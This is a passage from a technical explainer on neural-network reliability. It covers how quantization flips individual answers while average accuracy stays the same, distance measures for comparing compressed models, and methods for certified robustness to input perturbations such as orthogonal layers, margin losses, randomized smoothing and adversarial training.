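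The loss can also fall without any gain in tolerance. For example, multiplying the last layer by 10 raises every margin but leaves the distance to the nearest tie unchanged. In the two-layer network at the input (1, 1), this reduces the loss from 0.31 to 0.00005 if the first answer is correct.

Training can converge reliably and still produce a model that amplifies input errors, because tolerance to those errors depends on how steeply the output changes with the input. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight w, and the training data pair the input 0.01 with the target 1 and −0.01 with −1. With a squared-error loss and a suitable step size, gradient descent converges to w = 100 from any starting point and returns there after any disturbance to w, but the trained model multiplies every input error by 100.

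Ordinary loss does not measure tolerance to weight faults either. Wu and colleagues define a separate "faulty loss", the average or worst loss after a given type of fault. They count two sets of weights as different models even when both compute the same function, because a fault may affect them differently. The pairs (1, 1) and (1.34, 0.74) above are an example.

For classifiers with two possible answers, random faults provably need not increase the amount of training data required to find a nearly optimal model. The worst possible faults can increase that amount in proportion to the number of faulty versions each model has. These results do not bound the computing time needed to find the model.

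## Why equal average accuracy can hide changes that matter for safety

Suppose a network sorts 10,000 cases into dangerous and safe, and gets 95 percent of them right. Engineers then quantize it (store its weights with fewer bits) and run the same cases again. In the quantized copy, 150 answers that were right are now wrong, and 150 that were wrong are now right. Accuracy is still exactly 95 percent, but 3 percent of the answers differ.

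The table assumes that the original network missed 200 dangers and raised 300 false alarms. If each of the 150 new errors is a missed danger with a penalty of 100, and each of the 150 corrections removes a false alarm with a penalty of 1, the total penalty rises by 150 × 100 − 150 × 1, or 14,850. Other copies with the same accuracy and the same number of changed answers can have very different total penalties.

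| Network | Missed dangers | False alarms | Answers changed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 300 | none | 20,300 |
| Copy A: 150 more missed dangers, 150 fewer false alarms | 350 | 150 | 3% | 35,150 |
| Copy B: 150 fewer missed dangers, 150 more false alarms | 50 | 450 | 3% | 5,450 |
| Copy C: equal numbers of new and corrected errors of each kind | 200 | 300 | 3% | 20,300 |

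Copy C could miss 100 dangers that the original caught and catch 100 that the original missed. The total harm would be the same, but it would fall on different people.

### How far two equally accurate models can differ

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, prove that models with equal accuracy can differ widely in which cases they get right. If two models each have accuracy *a* and are both right on a share *b* of the cases, each is right alone on a share *a* − *b*, so correctness flips (changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right) make up 2(*a* − *b*) of the cases. The overlap *b* can be as large as *a* or, when *a* is above one half, as small as 2*a* − 1. Two models with 95 percent accuracy can thus differ in correctness on up to 10 percent of cases, and two models with 60 percent accuracy on up to 80 percent.

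The change in accuracy is the share of answers that go from wrong to right minus the share that go from right to wrong. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) quantized the language model Teuken-7B to 4 bits and tested it on 1,838 questions about everyday physical tasks. Accuracy fell only from 68.9 to 68.7 percent, but 4.84 percent of the answers flipped between right and wrong. About 2.5 percent of the answers must therefore have gone from right to wrong, and about 2.3 percent from wrong to right.

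### Why the flips nearly cancel

*Accuracy is Not All You Need*, by Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, gave the first systematic account of this effect in compressed language models. In 2021, Xu and colleagues had already measured how often compressed versions of BERT kept the original's labels, and Hooker and colleagues had studied which examples image networks classify differently after compression.

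Dutta and colleagues compared 16-bit Llama 2 and Yi chat models of 6 to 70 billion weights with copies made by six quantization methods. Across seven tests, accuracy changed by 0 to 2 percent, but correctness flips reached 13.6 percent. Only one method, which stored weights in 8 bits and kept intermediate values in 16, caused almost no flips. Harder tests produced more flips. One 4-bit method flipped 8 to 16 percent of answers on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, depending on the model, but only 3 to 6 percent on the physical tasks that Qamar and colleagues also used.

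Errors in the weights correct about as many answers as they spoil, even though a right answer can change to any of several wrong ones and a wrong answer has only one right option to change to. Dutta and colleagues explain this balance with margins, the gaps between the probabilities of the best and second-best options. For the largest Llama 2 model on MMLU, the average gap was 0.758 when the answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Wrong answers therefore changed more easily, and a 4-bit method altered 13.2 percent of them compared with 5.0 percent of the right ones.

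Suppose such a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Quantization then makes 30 of the right answers wrong and switches about 53 of the wrong answers to a different option. If a third of those 53 switch to the right option, as they would by chance with four options, about 18 answers become correct and accuracy falls by 1.2 points. If half do, because the right option was often the model's second choice, about 26 become correct and accuracy falls by only 0.4 points.

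Spoiled and corrected answers tend to balance, but less so in very accurate models, which have few wrong answers to correct. In the opening example, the 150 spoiled answers are 1.6 percent of the right ones, while the 150 corrected answers are 30 percent of the wrong ones. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, compressed Laya, a model with 421 million weights that chooses among named options in tasks such as routing support tickets. Averaged over several methods, compression changed 1.7 percent of its right decisions and 11.5 percent of its wrong ones. At those rates, a network with 95 percent accuracy would lose about 164 right answers in 10,000 and gain at most 57. Accuracy would fall by about one point, which would show that something had changed but understate how much.

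Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text, can hide changes in the same way. It is calculated from the average log probability the model gives to the actual tokens. If one token's probability doubles and another's halves, perplexity stays the same.

Longer answers can reveal differences that multiple-choice tests miss. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the models' replies in two-turn conversations. The largest Llama 2 model's score fell from 7.43 to 7.02 out of 10 with the 4-bit method, although its MMLU accuracy stayed within 1 percent of the original's. When asked to list only books published after 1980, the 4-bit copy included one from 1954. Results were mixed for the smaller models. Some copies scored higher than their originals, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in the grading, so noise may also explain part of the small losses.

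### Answer changes and the rounding floor

Correctness flips leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. These changes can also matter, for example when a medical program replaces one wrong diagnosis with a more dangerous one. When Dutta and colleagues included them, the total number of changed answers rose by 19 percent on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, and by 43 percent on MMLU.

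Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, counted every answer that changed when they simulated simple rounding of a model's weights. They tested two small Qwen3 models, with about 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The bit counts in the table include fractions because scale factors are stored with each group of weights.

| Model | Bits per weight | Accuracy | Answers that differ from the 8-bit copy |
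|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8.25 | 49.5% | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.25 | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.25 | 47.3% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.25 | 36.8% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.25 | 67.5% | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.25 | 67.6% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.25 | 65.1% | 18.5% |

At 6.25 bits, the smaller model is slightly more accurate than at 8.25, but it answers nearly one question in six differently. Khan and T do not say how many of these changes are correctness flips. Such flips made up 70 to 84 percent of all answer changes in tests by Dutta and colleagues, and 58 percent in one test of Laya. If the same proportions apply here, about 9 to 13 percent of the smaller model's answers are correctness flips.

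Even the mildest rounding would cause part of this change. The 8-bit copy of the smaller model already differs from the 16-bit original on 5.0 percent of the questions, although their accuracies are 49.5 and 49.6 percent. The 15.8 percent is about three times this minimum. The 5.0 percent should not be subtracted from the 15.8 percent, because the same question can change in both comparisons. For correctness flips, the minimum is close to zero, judging by the 8-bit method that caused almost none in Dutta and colleagues' tests.

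The baseline rate of changed decisions depends on the model and on how the test is run. When Khan and Tiwari reran Laya in 32-bit arithmetic with different batch sizes, none of 2,294 decisions changed. Switching to bf16 changed 21, and rounding the weights to 4 bits changed 253. They also cite Blagojevich and Sunderland, who found that differences in software, restarts and batching changed up to 0.92 percent of decisions in two other models.

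Without such a floor, researchers can blame quantization for changes that have another cause. On WinoGrande, a test with two options per question, Rababah and colleagues found that 8-bit copies agreed with their originals only slightly more often than chance. Perplexity on a standard text was about a quarter higher for the 8-bit copies than for the originals, but changed little from 8 bits down to 5. Rounding to 8 bits normally has a far smaller effect, so the gap between the originals and all the copies may come from a difference in testing software. Rababah and colleagues also infer a flip rate of 31.8 percent from a case where both models were right on 68.2 percent of questions, but the remaining questions include some that both got wrong. Their proof does not depend on these measurements.

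These effects don't seem to require quantization. Khan and T added random noise to the smaller model's weights, with the same average squared error as 4-bit rounding. The noise changed 45 to 68 percent of the answers, compared with 51 percent for rounding.

Larger models and better methods should do better than simple rounding of small models. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method designed to keep a model's output probabilities close to the original's. Across 15 prompts, a copy of Qwen3-8B with 5.70 bits per weight chose the same token as the original at more than 96 percent of positions. At each position, the copy received the original's text so far, so earlier differences could not accumulate.

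### The argument from unequal costs

The argument against relying on accuracy has three premises: harm occurs in particular cases, some errors are more serious than others, and the people and equipment around a network have adapted to its old outputs.

When the new copy misses one patient's tumour, correcting an error in another patient's scan doesn't help the first patient. The changes can also be more common on unfamiliar inputs. Rounding Laya's weights to 4 bits changed 4.3 percent of its decisions on the kinds of task it was trained for, but 21.4 percent on public exam and commonsense questions unlike its training data. These questions are a stress test, because Laya's margins on them were small and it answered only 37 percent correctly. Still, in all 35 compressed versions that changed any decisions on familiar tasks, the share of changed decisions was at least as high on the unfamiliar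 questions. A test on familiar data can therefore understate how many decisions change in unusual situations, which may include the dangerous ones.

Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed danger and a false alarm. It can also fail to reflect a harmful behaviour if the test contains no examples of it. This happened with the agent that became easier to mislead after a hardware fault but still completed about as many tasks as before.

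Unequal losses also change the probability of danger at which a network should raise an alarm. With the values above, a missed danger counts as a loss of 100 and a false alarm as a loss of 1. For a case with probability *p* of danger, the average loss is 100*p* without an alarm and 1 − *p* with one. If the probabilities are accurate, raising the alarm is better whenever *p* is above 1/101, or about 1 percent. Suppose quantization lowers *p* for one case from 1.5 to 0.5 percent. The alarm no longer sounds, but the more likely answer is "safe" both times, so a count of changed answers does not include this case, and the total variation is only 0.01.

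Compression can greatly change the probabilities a model reports while changing few of its answers. When Khan and Tiwari deleted the top six of Laya's 28 layers, only 0.7 percent of its decisions changed on 1,494 test items, but its calibration error rose from about 6 to 39 percent. To calculate this error, answers are grouped by reported probability, and the gap between each group's average probability and the share of its answers that are right is averaged across all answers. With seven layers deleted, the average reported probability fell from 92 to 35 percent. A system that sends every answer below 80 percent to a person would then send more than half of them, even though most decisions hadn't changed.

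Engineers can repair much of this shift. Dividing the scores by one fitted number, called a temperature, reduced the calibration error of the six-layer version to 3.6 percent without any labelled data, though the error was still 7.1 percent on a set with unfamiliar answer options. Engineers still have to notice that the old threshold no longer fits, which they can't see from an accuracy test.

People who review a network's outputs learn from experience where it tends to fail. Suppose this lets them catch 400 of the original network's 500 errors. If an altered copy corrects 150 of those 400 errors but makes 150 new ones where the reviewers don't expect them and so miss them, the number of uncaught errors rises from 100 to 250, even though accuracy stays at 95 percent.

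Equal accuracy therefore does not show that a copy is as safe as its original. The copy could be less safe or, like copy B in the opening table, much safer.

### Measures that show the difference

The simplest additional measure is the share of answers that differ between the two versions. It needs no labelled data, so an engineer can compute it on the inputs the system actually receives, including unusual ones. Counting correctness flips requires labels, but it lets the engineer report new errors and corrections separately.

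Distances between probabilities, such as total variation, can reveal a shift before any answer changes. Qamar and colleagues also use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the mean of the KL divergences of each set of probabilities from the average of the two sets. It lies between 0 and 1 with base-2 logarithms. Unlike KL divergence, it stays finite when one model gives an answer zero probability.

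Felicio proves that an answer can change only if the total variation on that input is at least half the gap between the top two probabilities. For the answer to change, the fall in the top probability and the rise in the one that overtakes it must together at least equal the gap, and neither can exceed the total variation. For the input (1, 1), the two-layer network gives probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, a gap of 0.462, so the answer cannot change until the total variation reaches 0.231. In the earlier table, the answer was unchanged at a total variation of 0.109 and had changed at 0.244.

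Felicio also tested how often KL divergence and total variation put two compressed models in the wrong order by number of changed tokens. For results from different models and texts, KL divergence got the order wrong in 10.8 percent of comparisons and total variation in 1.3 percent. KL divergence's error rate fell to 0.2 percent when both results came from the same model and text.

When engineers remove parts of a network, total variation can be large even though few answers change. Deleting eight of Laya's layers produced an average total variation of 0.61, but only 2.4 percent of its decisions changed. Total variation also depends on which probabilities a study compares. In the Teuken test, Qamar and colleagues found a total variation of 0.56 over all the tokens that could follow the question. They chose the answers by scoring the full text of each option, so the 0.56 does not measure how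 much the options' probabilities changed.

An average distance can hide a few large changes, just as average accuracy can. An average total variation of 0.01 over 10,000 cases could mean a shift of 0.01 in every case, or a complete reversal in 100 cases and no change in the rest. A worst-case measure is the largest change over a stated set of inputs. If that set contains only test cases, the change may be larger on other inputs, and only a certificate can rule this out for inputs between the test cases.

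None of these distances measures how much a change hurts performance. Felicio compared two versions of Gemma-3-4B, each with weights removed by a different method. On a set of mathematics problems, both had the same KL divergence from the original and changed nearly the same share of tokens, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy while the other gained 4.8.

Cost-weighted error measures the cost directly. It is the average

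(1/n) · Σ c(yᵢ, aᵢ),

where yᵢ is the true label of case *i*, aᵢ is the network's answer and c is the cost of giving that answer when that label is true. In the opening example, it is 2.03 per case for the original, 3.52 for copy A and 0.55 for copy B. The measure requires labels and an agreed set of costs. A few expensive errors can dominate it, so the test must contain enough dangerous cases to estimate how often the network misses them.

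### Objections

Most changes fall on answers that were already uncertain, but this alone does not show that little is lost. Across six ways of compressing Laya, 23.4 percent of decisions changed in the fifth of cases where the original was least confident, compared with 2.62 percent in the most confident fifth. Khan and Tiwari point out that a system that already sends uncertain cases to a person will expose its users to few of these changes.

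This protection is incomplete, however. In 10,000 cases, the most confident fifth would still contain about 52 changed decisions that no reviewer sees. The filter also works only if the copy's probabilities mean the same thing as the original's, and this failed badly when layers were deleted. And if missing a danger is 100 times as bad as raising a false alarm, even a 99 percent probability of "safe" is a borderline case.

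A changed output may also be an improvement. When 4-bit rounding changed 171 of Laya's decisions on 800 unfamiliar questions, 52 went from right to wrong and 48 from wrong to right. Dutta and colleagues accept that flips are only a warning and may not lead to visible harm, and that accuracy may be sufficient when the test closely resembles the actual use. The number of changes is therefore a reason to investigate a copy, but not enough to decide whether to reject it. Even with equal accuracy, the copy could be better or worse, depending on how the harm from its new errors compares with the benefit of its corrections.

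The last objection is that matching a faulty original does not make a copy safe. A perfect copy of a network that misses 200 dangers misses the same 200, and Qamar and colleagues state that their distances do not establish correctness or safety. Closeness is useful because evidence about the original remains valid for the copy. If at most a share *s* of answers changed, and no change can raise the cost of a case by more than C, the average cost rises by at most *s* · C. With C = 100, changing 0.1 percent of answers adds at most 0.1 per case, while changing 3 percent could add 3, which is more than the original's average cost of 2.03.

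The bound applies only to the kinds of cases on which the engineer measured *s*, and only if the system acts on the chosen answer rather than on a probability threshold. Within those limits, engineers can use the original's test results and operating record as evidence for a close copy. A copy that differs more needs its own tests, even if its accuracy is higher. If the original is not safe enough, engineers should correct it and test the new version from scratch, because the correction is meant to change how it behaves.

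## Designing and training networks to withstand input changes

In an ordinary network such as the ResNet-56 described earlier, an input change with a norm of 0.07 can change the answer. Engineers can make a network withstand larger changes in several ways. They can build it from layers that never enlarge a change and train it to have large margins, run it on many noisy copies of each input and take the most common answer, or train it on the worst changes an algorithm can find. Layers that never enlarge a change provide a guarantee that always holds, voting over noisy copies provides one that holds with high probability, and training on the worst changes provides none.

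### Layers that never stretch a change

A certificate divides the margin by √2 times an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, so the bound must be reasonably tight for the certificate to be useful. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2, which takes a single run of the network to compute.

The simplest method is to divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm. In the two-layer network, this turns diag(3, 1) and diag(1, 2) into diag(1, 1/3) and diag(1/2, 1). At the input (1, 1), the margin falls from 1 to 1/6, but the certified radius is still the 0.118 that the product bound of 6 gave before, because the division only rescales the scores. The two layers still stretch different directions most, so the network's true Lipschitz constant is 1/2, half the new product bound of 1.

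Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss. They rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so a chain of them has a constant of exactly 1. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. An ordinary training step changes W to lower the training loss, which generally breaks this condition. Engineers can enforce orthogonality with a penalty, a formula or a special optimizer.

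### Keeping the matrices orthogonal

Cisse and colleagues introduced the penalty in 2017, for what they called Parseval networks. They added

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

to the loss for each layer, where the norm is the Euclidean norm of all the matrix entries and β sets the strength. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along certain perpendicular directions, and the largest is the spectral norm. The penalty is zero only when all of them equal 1. With suitable settings, one gradient step on the penalty alone turns a singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. Starting from 0.5, four steps give 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999.

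According to Brau and colleagues, there is time for only a few of these steps after each weight update in training, so the matrices end up close to orthogonal but not exactly so. Small excesses in their norms compound in a deep network. If each of fifty layers has a spectral norm of 1.01, the product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is 1.64, and an engineer who assumed a constant of 1 could report radii 64 percent larger than the bound supports. The engineer therefore has to bound the norms of the finished matrices before relying on certificates.

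With a formula, the matrix has the right norm whatever the training algorithm does. The algorithm adjusts a matrix θ of free parameters, and the layer uses a matrix W computed from θ. One construction is

A = θ − θᵀ, and then W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Swapping the rows and columns of A gives −A, so Wᵀ = exp(−A) and WᵀW = exp(−A) · exp(A) = I. For example, if θ has rows (0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.9), then A has rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), and W has rows (0.878, −0.479) and (0.479, 0.878). This matrix rotates every vector by 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. If training raises the 0.6 to 0.7, the rotation becomes 0.6 radians, and W still doesn't change the length of any vector.

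Other formulas replace the series with a matrix inverse (the Cayley transform) or rescale the columns of θ so that the norm is at most 1 (the AOL layer). All of them slow training because the program must evaluate the formula and its derivatives at every step. After training, an engineer can usually compute W once and store it, so the layer runs as fast as an ordinary one. Some convolutional versions remain slower in use because each layer needs a Fourier transform and its inverse.

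An optimizer can instead start with orthogonal matrices and change them only by small rotations. At each step, it removes the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality, then multiplies each matrix W by exp(A) for a small matrix A with Aᵀ = −A. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used this method to train image networks with up to two billion weights. Computing exp(A) exactly would take too long, so LipNeXt uses only I + A + A²/2 when A is small and adds one or two more terms when A is larger.

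The shortened series only approximates a rotation. In two dimensions, an intended rotation by t radians also stretches vectors by a fraction of about t⁴/8. This is 0.0000002 for t = 0.035, the largest angle for which the series would stop at A²/2. Ten thousand such errors could add up to 0.2 percent, so the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the training data.

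This optimizer works on matrices but not directly on convolutions. An image network processes many grids of numbers, called channels. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution within one channel preserves all distances only if it shifts the grid, with or without reversing its signs. The proof treats opposite edges of the grid as joined. LipNeXt therefore uses no convolutions. It shifts a quarter of the channels by one position and mixes the channels with learned orthogonal matrices. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 85.0 to 62.2 percent without the shifts, because the network could no longer combine neighbouring positions. Shifting every channel gave 79.0 percent.

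### Why ReLU limits these networks

ReLU often shrinks changes in its input because it turns every negative number into zero. A network that combines ReLU with matrices of norm 1 is therefore often less steep than its bound allows, and it can't represent some simple functions.

One of these functions is the absolute value |x|, which equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Turning x into the pair (x, −x) and adding the two results each have a norm of √2. Reducing both norms to 1 gives |x|/2, which has half the slope. No other network of this kind computes |x| exactly. For the slope to be 1 or −1 everywhere, every ReLU that carries part of the signal would have to stay on, which would make the network linear.

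In 2019, Anil and colleagues proposed GroupSort, an alternative to ReLU that divides a layer's numbers into small groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges a vector's numbers, so it preserves the vector's length, and it never moves two vectors further apart. For example, a network with GroupSort can compute |x| using two matrices of norm 1. The first matrix turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2), and sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). The second matrix subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|.

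Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Their proof uses the max norm, and Brau and colleagues note that it does not carry over directly to the Euclidean norm. LipNeXt uses a related activation function that takes the absolute value of three quarters of its inputs and leaves the rest unchanged.

Residual layers make ReLU usable again. One design, called CPL, computes

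x − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀ ReLU(θx + b),

where ‖θ‖ is the spectral norm of θ. For a single number with θ = −1 and b = 0, the result is x + 2 · ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. The slope is 1 where the ReLU is off and −1 where it is on, so the layer never stretches a change. The theorem by Murari and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows that residual ReLU networks can approximate all single-output functions with a constant of 1.

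### Losses that enlarge the margin

A known Lipschitz constant is of little use without large margins. Rescaling the scores leaves every certificate unchanged. The certificates grow only if training enlarges the margins while the constant stays fixed.

Researchers often test these networks at a radius of 36/255, or 0.141, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A network with a constant of 1 needs a margin of √2 × 0.141, or 0.20, to certify that radius. Ordinary cross-entropy doesn't use this target. A hinge loss does:

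max(0, √2 · L · ε − m),

where ε is the desired radius and m is the score of the right answer minus the highest other score. With the target at 0.20, the loss is 0.15 for m = 0.05, 0.30 for a wrong answer with m = −0.10, and zero once m reaches 0.20.

A smoother loss subtracts an offset from the right answer's score, divides all the scores by a temperature and then applies cross-entropy. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, set both the offset and the temperature to 1/4. The offset roughly sets the target margin, and the temperature controls the balance between correcting mistakes and enlarging margins that are already comfortable.

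With two classes, an offset of 1/4 and the loss multiplied by the temperature (as is usual), one unit of extra margin lowers the loss at these rates:

| Temperature | When the scores tie | When the margin is already 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

At a temperature of 1, enlarging a margin of 1 counts more than half as much in training as resolving a tie. This helps explain Brau and colleagues' finding that higher temperatures raise certified accuracy at large radii but lower accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

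Some losses include certification in the classification task. GloRo adds an "abstain" answer whose score is √2 · L · ε above the second-highest score, so abstain scores highest whenever the margin is too small to certify radius ε. Because abstain is never the correct label, training makes such small margins less frequent. The loss for a network called BRONet gives less weight to examples whose margins are already well above the target.

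The same trade-off appears in Hu and colleagues' comparison of CIFAR-10 networks trained without extra images. The last three columns give certified accuracy in percent.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Radius 36/255 | Radius 72/255 | Radius 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| CPL | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| BRONet | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

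AOL has the lowest clean accuracy but the highest certified accuracy at the largest radius. The networks differ in their layers and sizes as well as their losses, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

### Results on larger photographs

Networks with bounded layers long did poorly on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained two versions of LipNeXt, each with two billion weights. The version trained for a radius of 36/255 had a clean accuracy of 57.0 percent and a certified accuracy of 41.2 percent. The version trained for a radius of 1 had a clean accuracy of 41.0 percent and a certified accuracy of 22.4 percent.

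At radius 1, this certified accuracy is 8 points above the best earlier result they list for a network of this kind. They also claim a 3-point gain at 36/255, but their table includes a BRONet with 86 million weights, trained with generated images, that reached 40.7 percent, only half a point less than LipNeXt. The two-billion-weight LipNeXt didn't use generated images and might do better with them. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, making a LipNeXt four times as wide raised its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 percent, so the method still benefits from larger networks.

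Both radii are small for photographs. A change of 36/255 can alter one colour value of one pixel by 36 brightness steps, but spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, it changes each value by less than a tenth of a step. Radius 1 allows about two thirds of a step per value. Noise that moves every value by one step has a norm of 1.5, so neither certificate covers it, although random noise of that size is far less likely to change an answer than the worst perturbation.

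### Transformers with an enforced bound

Attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so engineers have to modify a transformer before they can bound the whole network's constant. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) removed the layers that normalize tokens, because those layers have no useful Lipschitz bound. They also divided attention's dot products by the vectors' dimension d instead of the usual √d, which bounds attention's Lipschitz constant as long as the tokens stay below a known size.

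The residual layers needed a change too. Computing x + g(x) can double the bound at every layer even if g has a constant of 1. In a network with N layers, they used the weighted average

((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · g(x),

which keeps the bound at 1 if g has a constant of 1. Finally, they limited the norms of the weight matrices after every training step.

The table shows how well transformers with 145 million weights predicted the next token of internet text. The bounds use a norm based on the largest token, so they are not directly comparable with the Euclidean constants above.

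| Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| None (ordinary transformer) | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

Matching the ordinary transformer thus required a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. With this bound, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of about 10⁻²⁶³, which is too small to be useful. The bound grows so quickly because accurate models needed weight matrices with norms well above 1. When each norm is limited to 16, the two matrices in a single non-attention layer can together, in theory, stretch a change by a factor of more than 200.

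The true constant may be far lower. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in the transformer with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case, but the evidence is indirect because internal values can be small and still change steeply with the input.

Tight bounds worked for smaller models. A transformer with about two million weights and a bound below 2 reached 60 percent accuracy on Shakespeare's text. Its loss was lower than that of a published model, although that model may not have been carefully tuned. On CIFAR-10, two simple networks with bounds of 15.2 and 7,619 both reached 45 percent accuracy on clean images. Under attack, the network with the lower bound lost accuracy more slowly.

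### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, including transformers and networks whose scores can change abruptly. It makes many copies of an input, such as an image, and adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy. It then runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer.

Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the two most common answers under this noise. The result of the vote cannot change within a radius of

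(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Ψ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse function. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proposed this radius in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). For σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.32.

The formula is easiest to understand when there are two possible answers and the decision boundary is flat, at distance r from the input. A share Ψ(r/σ) of the noisy copies stays on the original side, so Ψ⁻¹(p_A) is r/σ and Ψ⁻¹(p_B) is −r/σ, and the formula gives exactly r.

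For any other boundary, the proof depends on a Lipschitz bound. Brau and colleagues cite a theorem by Salman and colleagues that Ψ⁻¹ of an answer's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, however steep the original classifier is. The gap between the Ψ⁻¹ values of two answers can therefore shrink by at most 2/σ per unit, so dividing the gap by 2/σ gives the radius. More noise lowers the bound but hides detail in the input, so engineers usually train the classifier on noisy inputs to limit the loss of accuracy.

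The program cannot compute the probabilities exactly, so it estimates them from the votes. If all N votes agree, then with 99.9 percent confidence the true probability of that answer is at least 0.001^(1/N), because with any lower probability the votes would all agree less than once in a thousand trials. For σ = 0.25 and two possible answers, unanimous votes certify these radii:

| Runs of the network | Certified radius |
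|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 |

Each tenfold increase in runs adds less to the radius than the one before. According to Hu and colleagues, certification takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, so most studies test at most 1,000 images. At 10 milliseconds per run, 10,000 runs done one at a time take 100 seconds, which is too slow for a car but may be acceptable for a medical scan.

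A certificate can also be wrong if the sampled votes agree more often than the true probability would predict. Hu and colleagues say this error rate is typically kept below 0.1 percent, but consider even that too high for security-critical uses. More runs can reduce it. If the votes are unanimous, doubling the number of runs lowers it from one in a thousand to one in a million for the same radius, so the total running time is probably a greater obstacle than the error rate.

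In *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, Jin, Yi and Huang (2025) analyse majority vote classifiers with noise in both the weights and the inputs. They derive a bound on the error rate for new data that holds for input changes within a certain radius. They penalise the spectral norms of the weight matrices when training with noise, because both the bound and the radius depend partly on those norms.

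### Training on the worst perturbations

Adversarial training, introduced earlier, keeps the usual architecture. Instead of the average loss on the examples themselves, it minimizes the average of the worst loss near each one:

min over W of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ; W), y) ],

where x is a training input and y its label.

The program has to search for the worst δ again whenever the weights change. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used a standard search on CIFAR-10. The search starts from a small random change to the image and computes whether raising each pixel value would increase the loss. It then moves every value by 2/255 in the direction that increases the loss, limiting the total change to each value to 8/255. Repeating this ten times for each image makes a training step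 take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

When the two-layer network's inputs are (1, 1) and the first answer is correct, changing each input by up to 0.1 can raise the loss from 0.31 to at most 0.47. The search easily finds this worst perturbation because the slope is the same everywhere nearby. In a deep network, the slope varies, and a ten-step search may miss the worst perturbation. If it does, training minimizes a loss lower than the true worst loss.

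Adversarial training does not guarantee a network's accuracy under the worst perturbations. Reported accuracy is measured only against known attacks, so it is an upper limit on this worst-case accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower limit.

The best network trained by Bartoldson and colleagues correctly classified 93.7 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 73.7 percent under a standard set of four attacks. Ordinary networks reach nearly 100 percent on unaltered images. Training used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Brau and colleagues still describe the result as the state of the art in 2026. Bartoldson and colleagues predict from a series of smaller training runs that accuracy under attack will level off near 90 percent. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern processors.

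They estimated human performance by having three team members classify the 2,629 altered images that fooled the network. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5 percent. The team judged 727 of the altered images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognizable or turned it into something else. Excluding those images, the network's accuracy under attack is 79.5 percent. The study is small, but its results are consistent with the earlier finding by Tramèr and colleagues that some permitted changes alter the right answer.

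### Why tolerance takes more data

Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for a particular task, no classifier can be both highly accurate and tolerant of small input changes. Prach and Lampert construct a different task, where such a classifier exists but no training algorithm can find it without an enormous number of examples.

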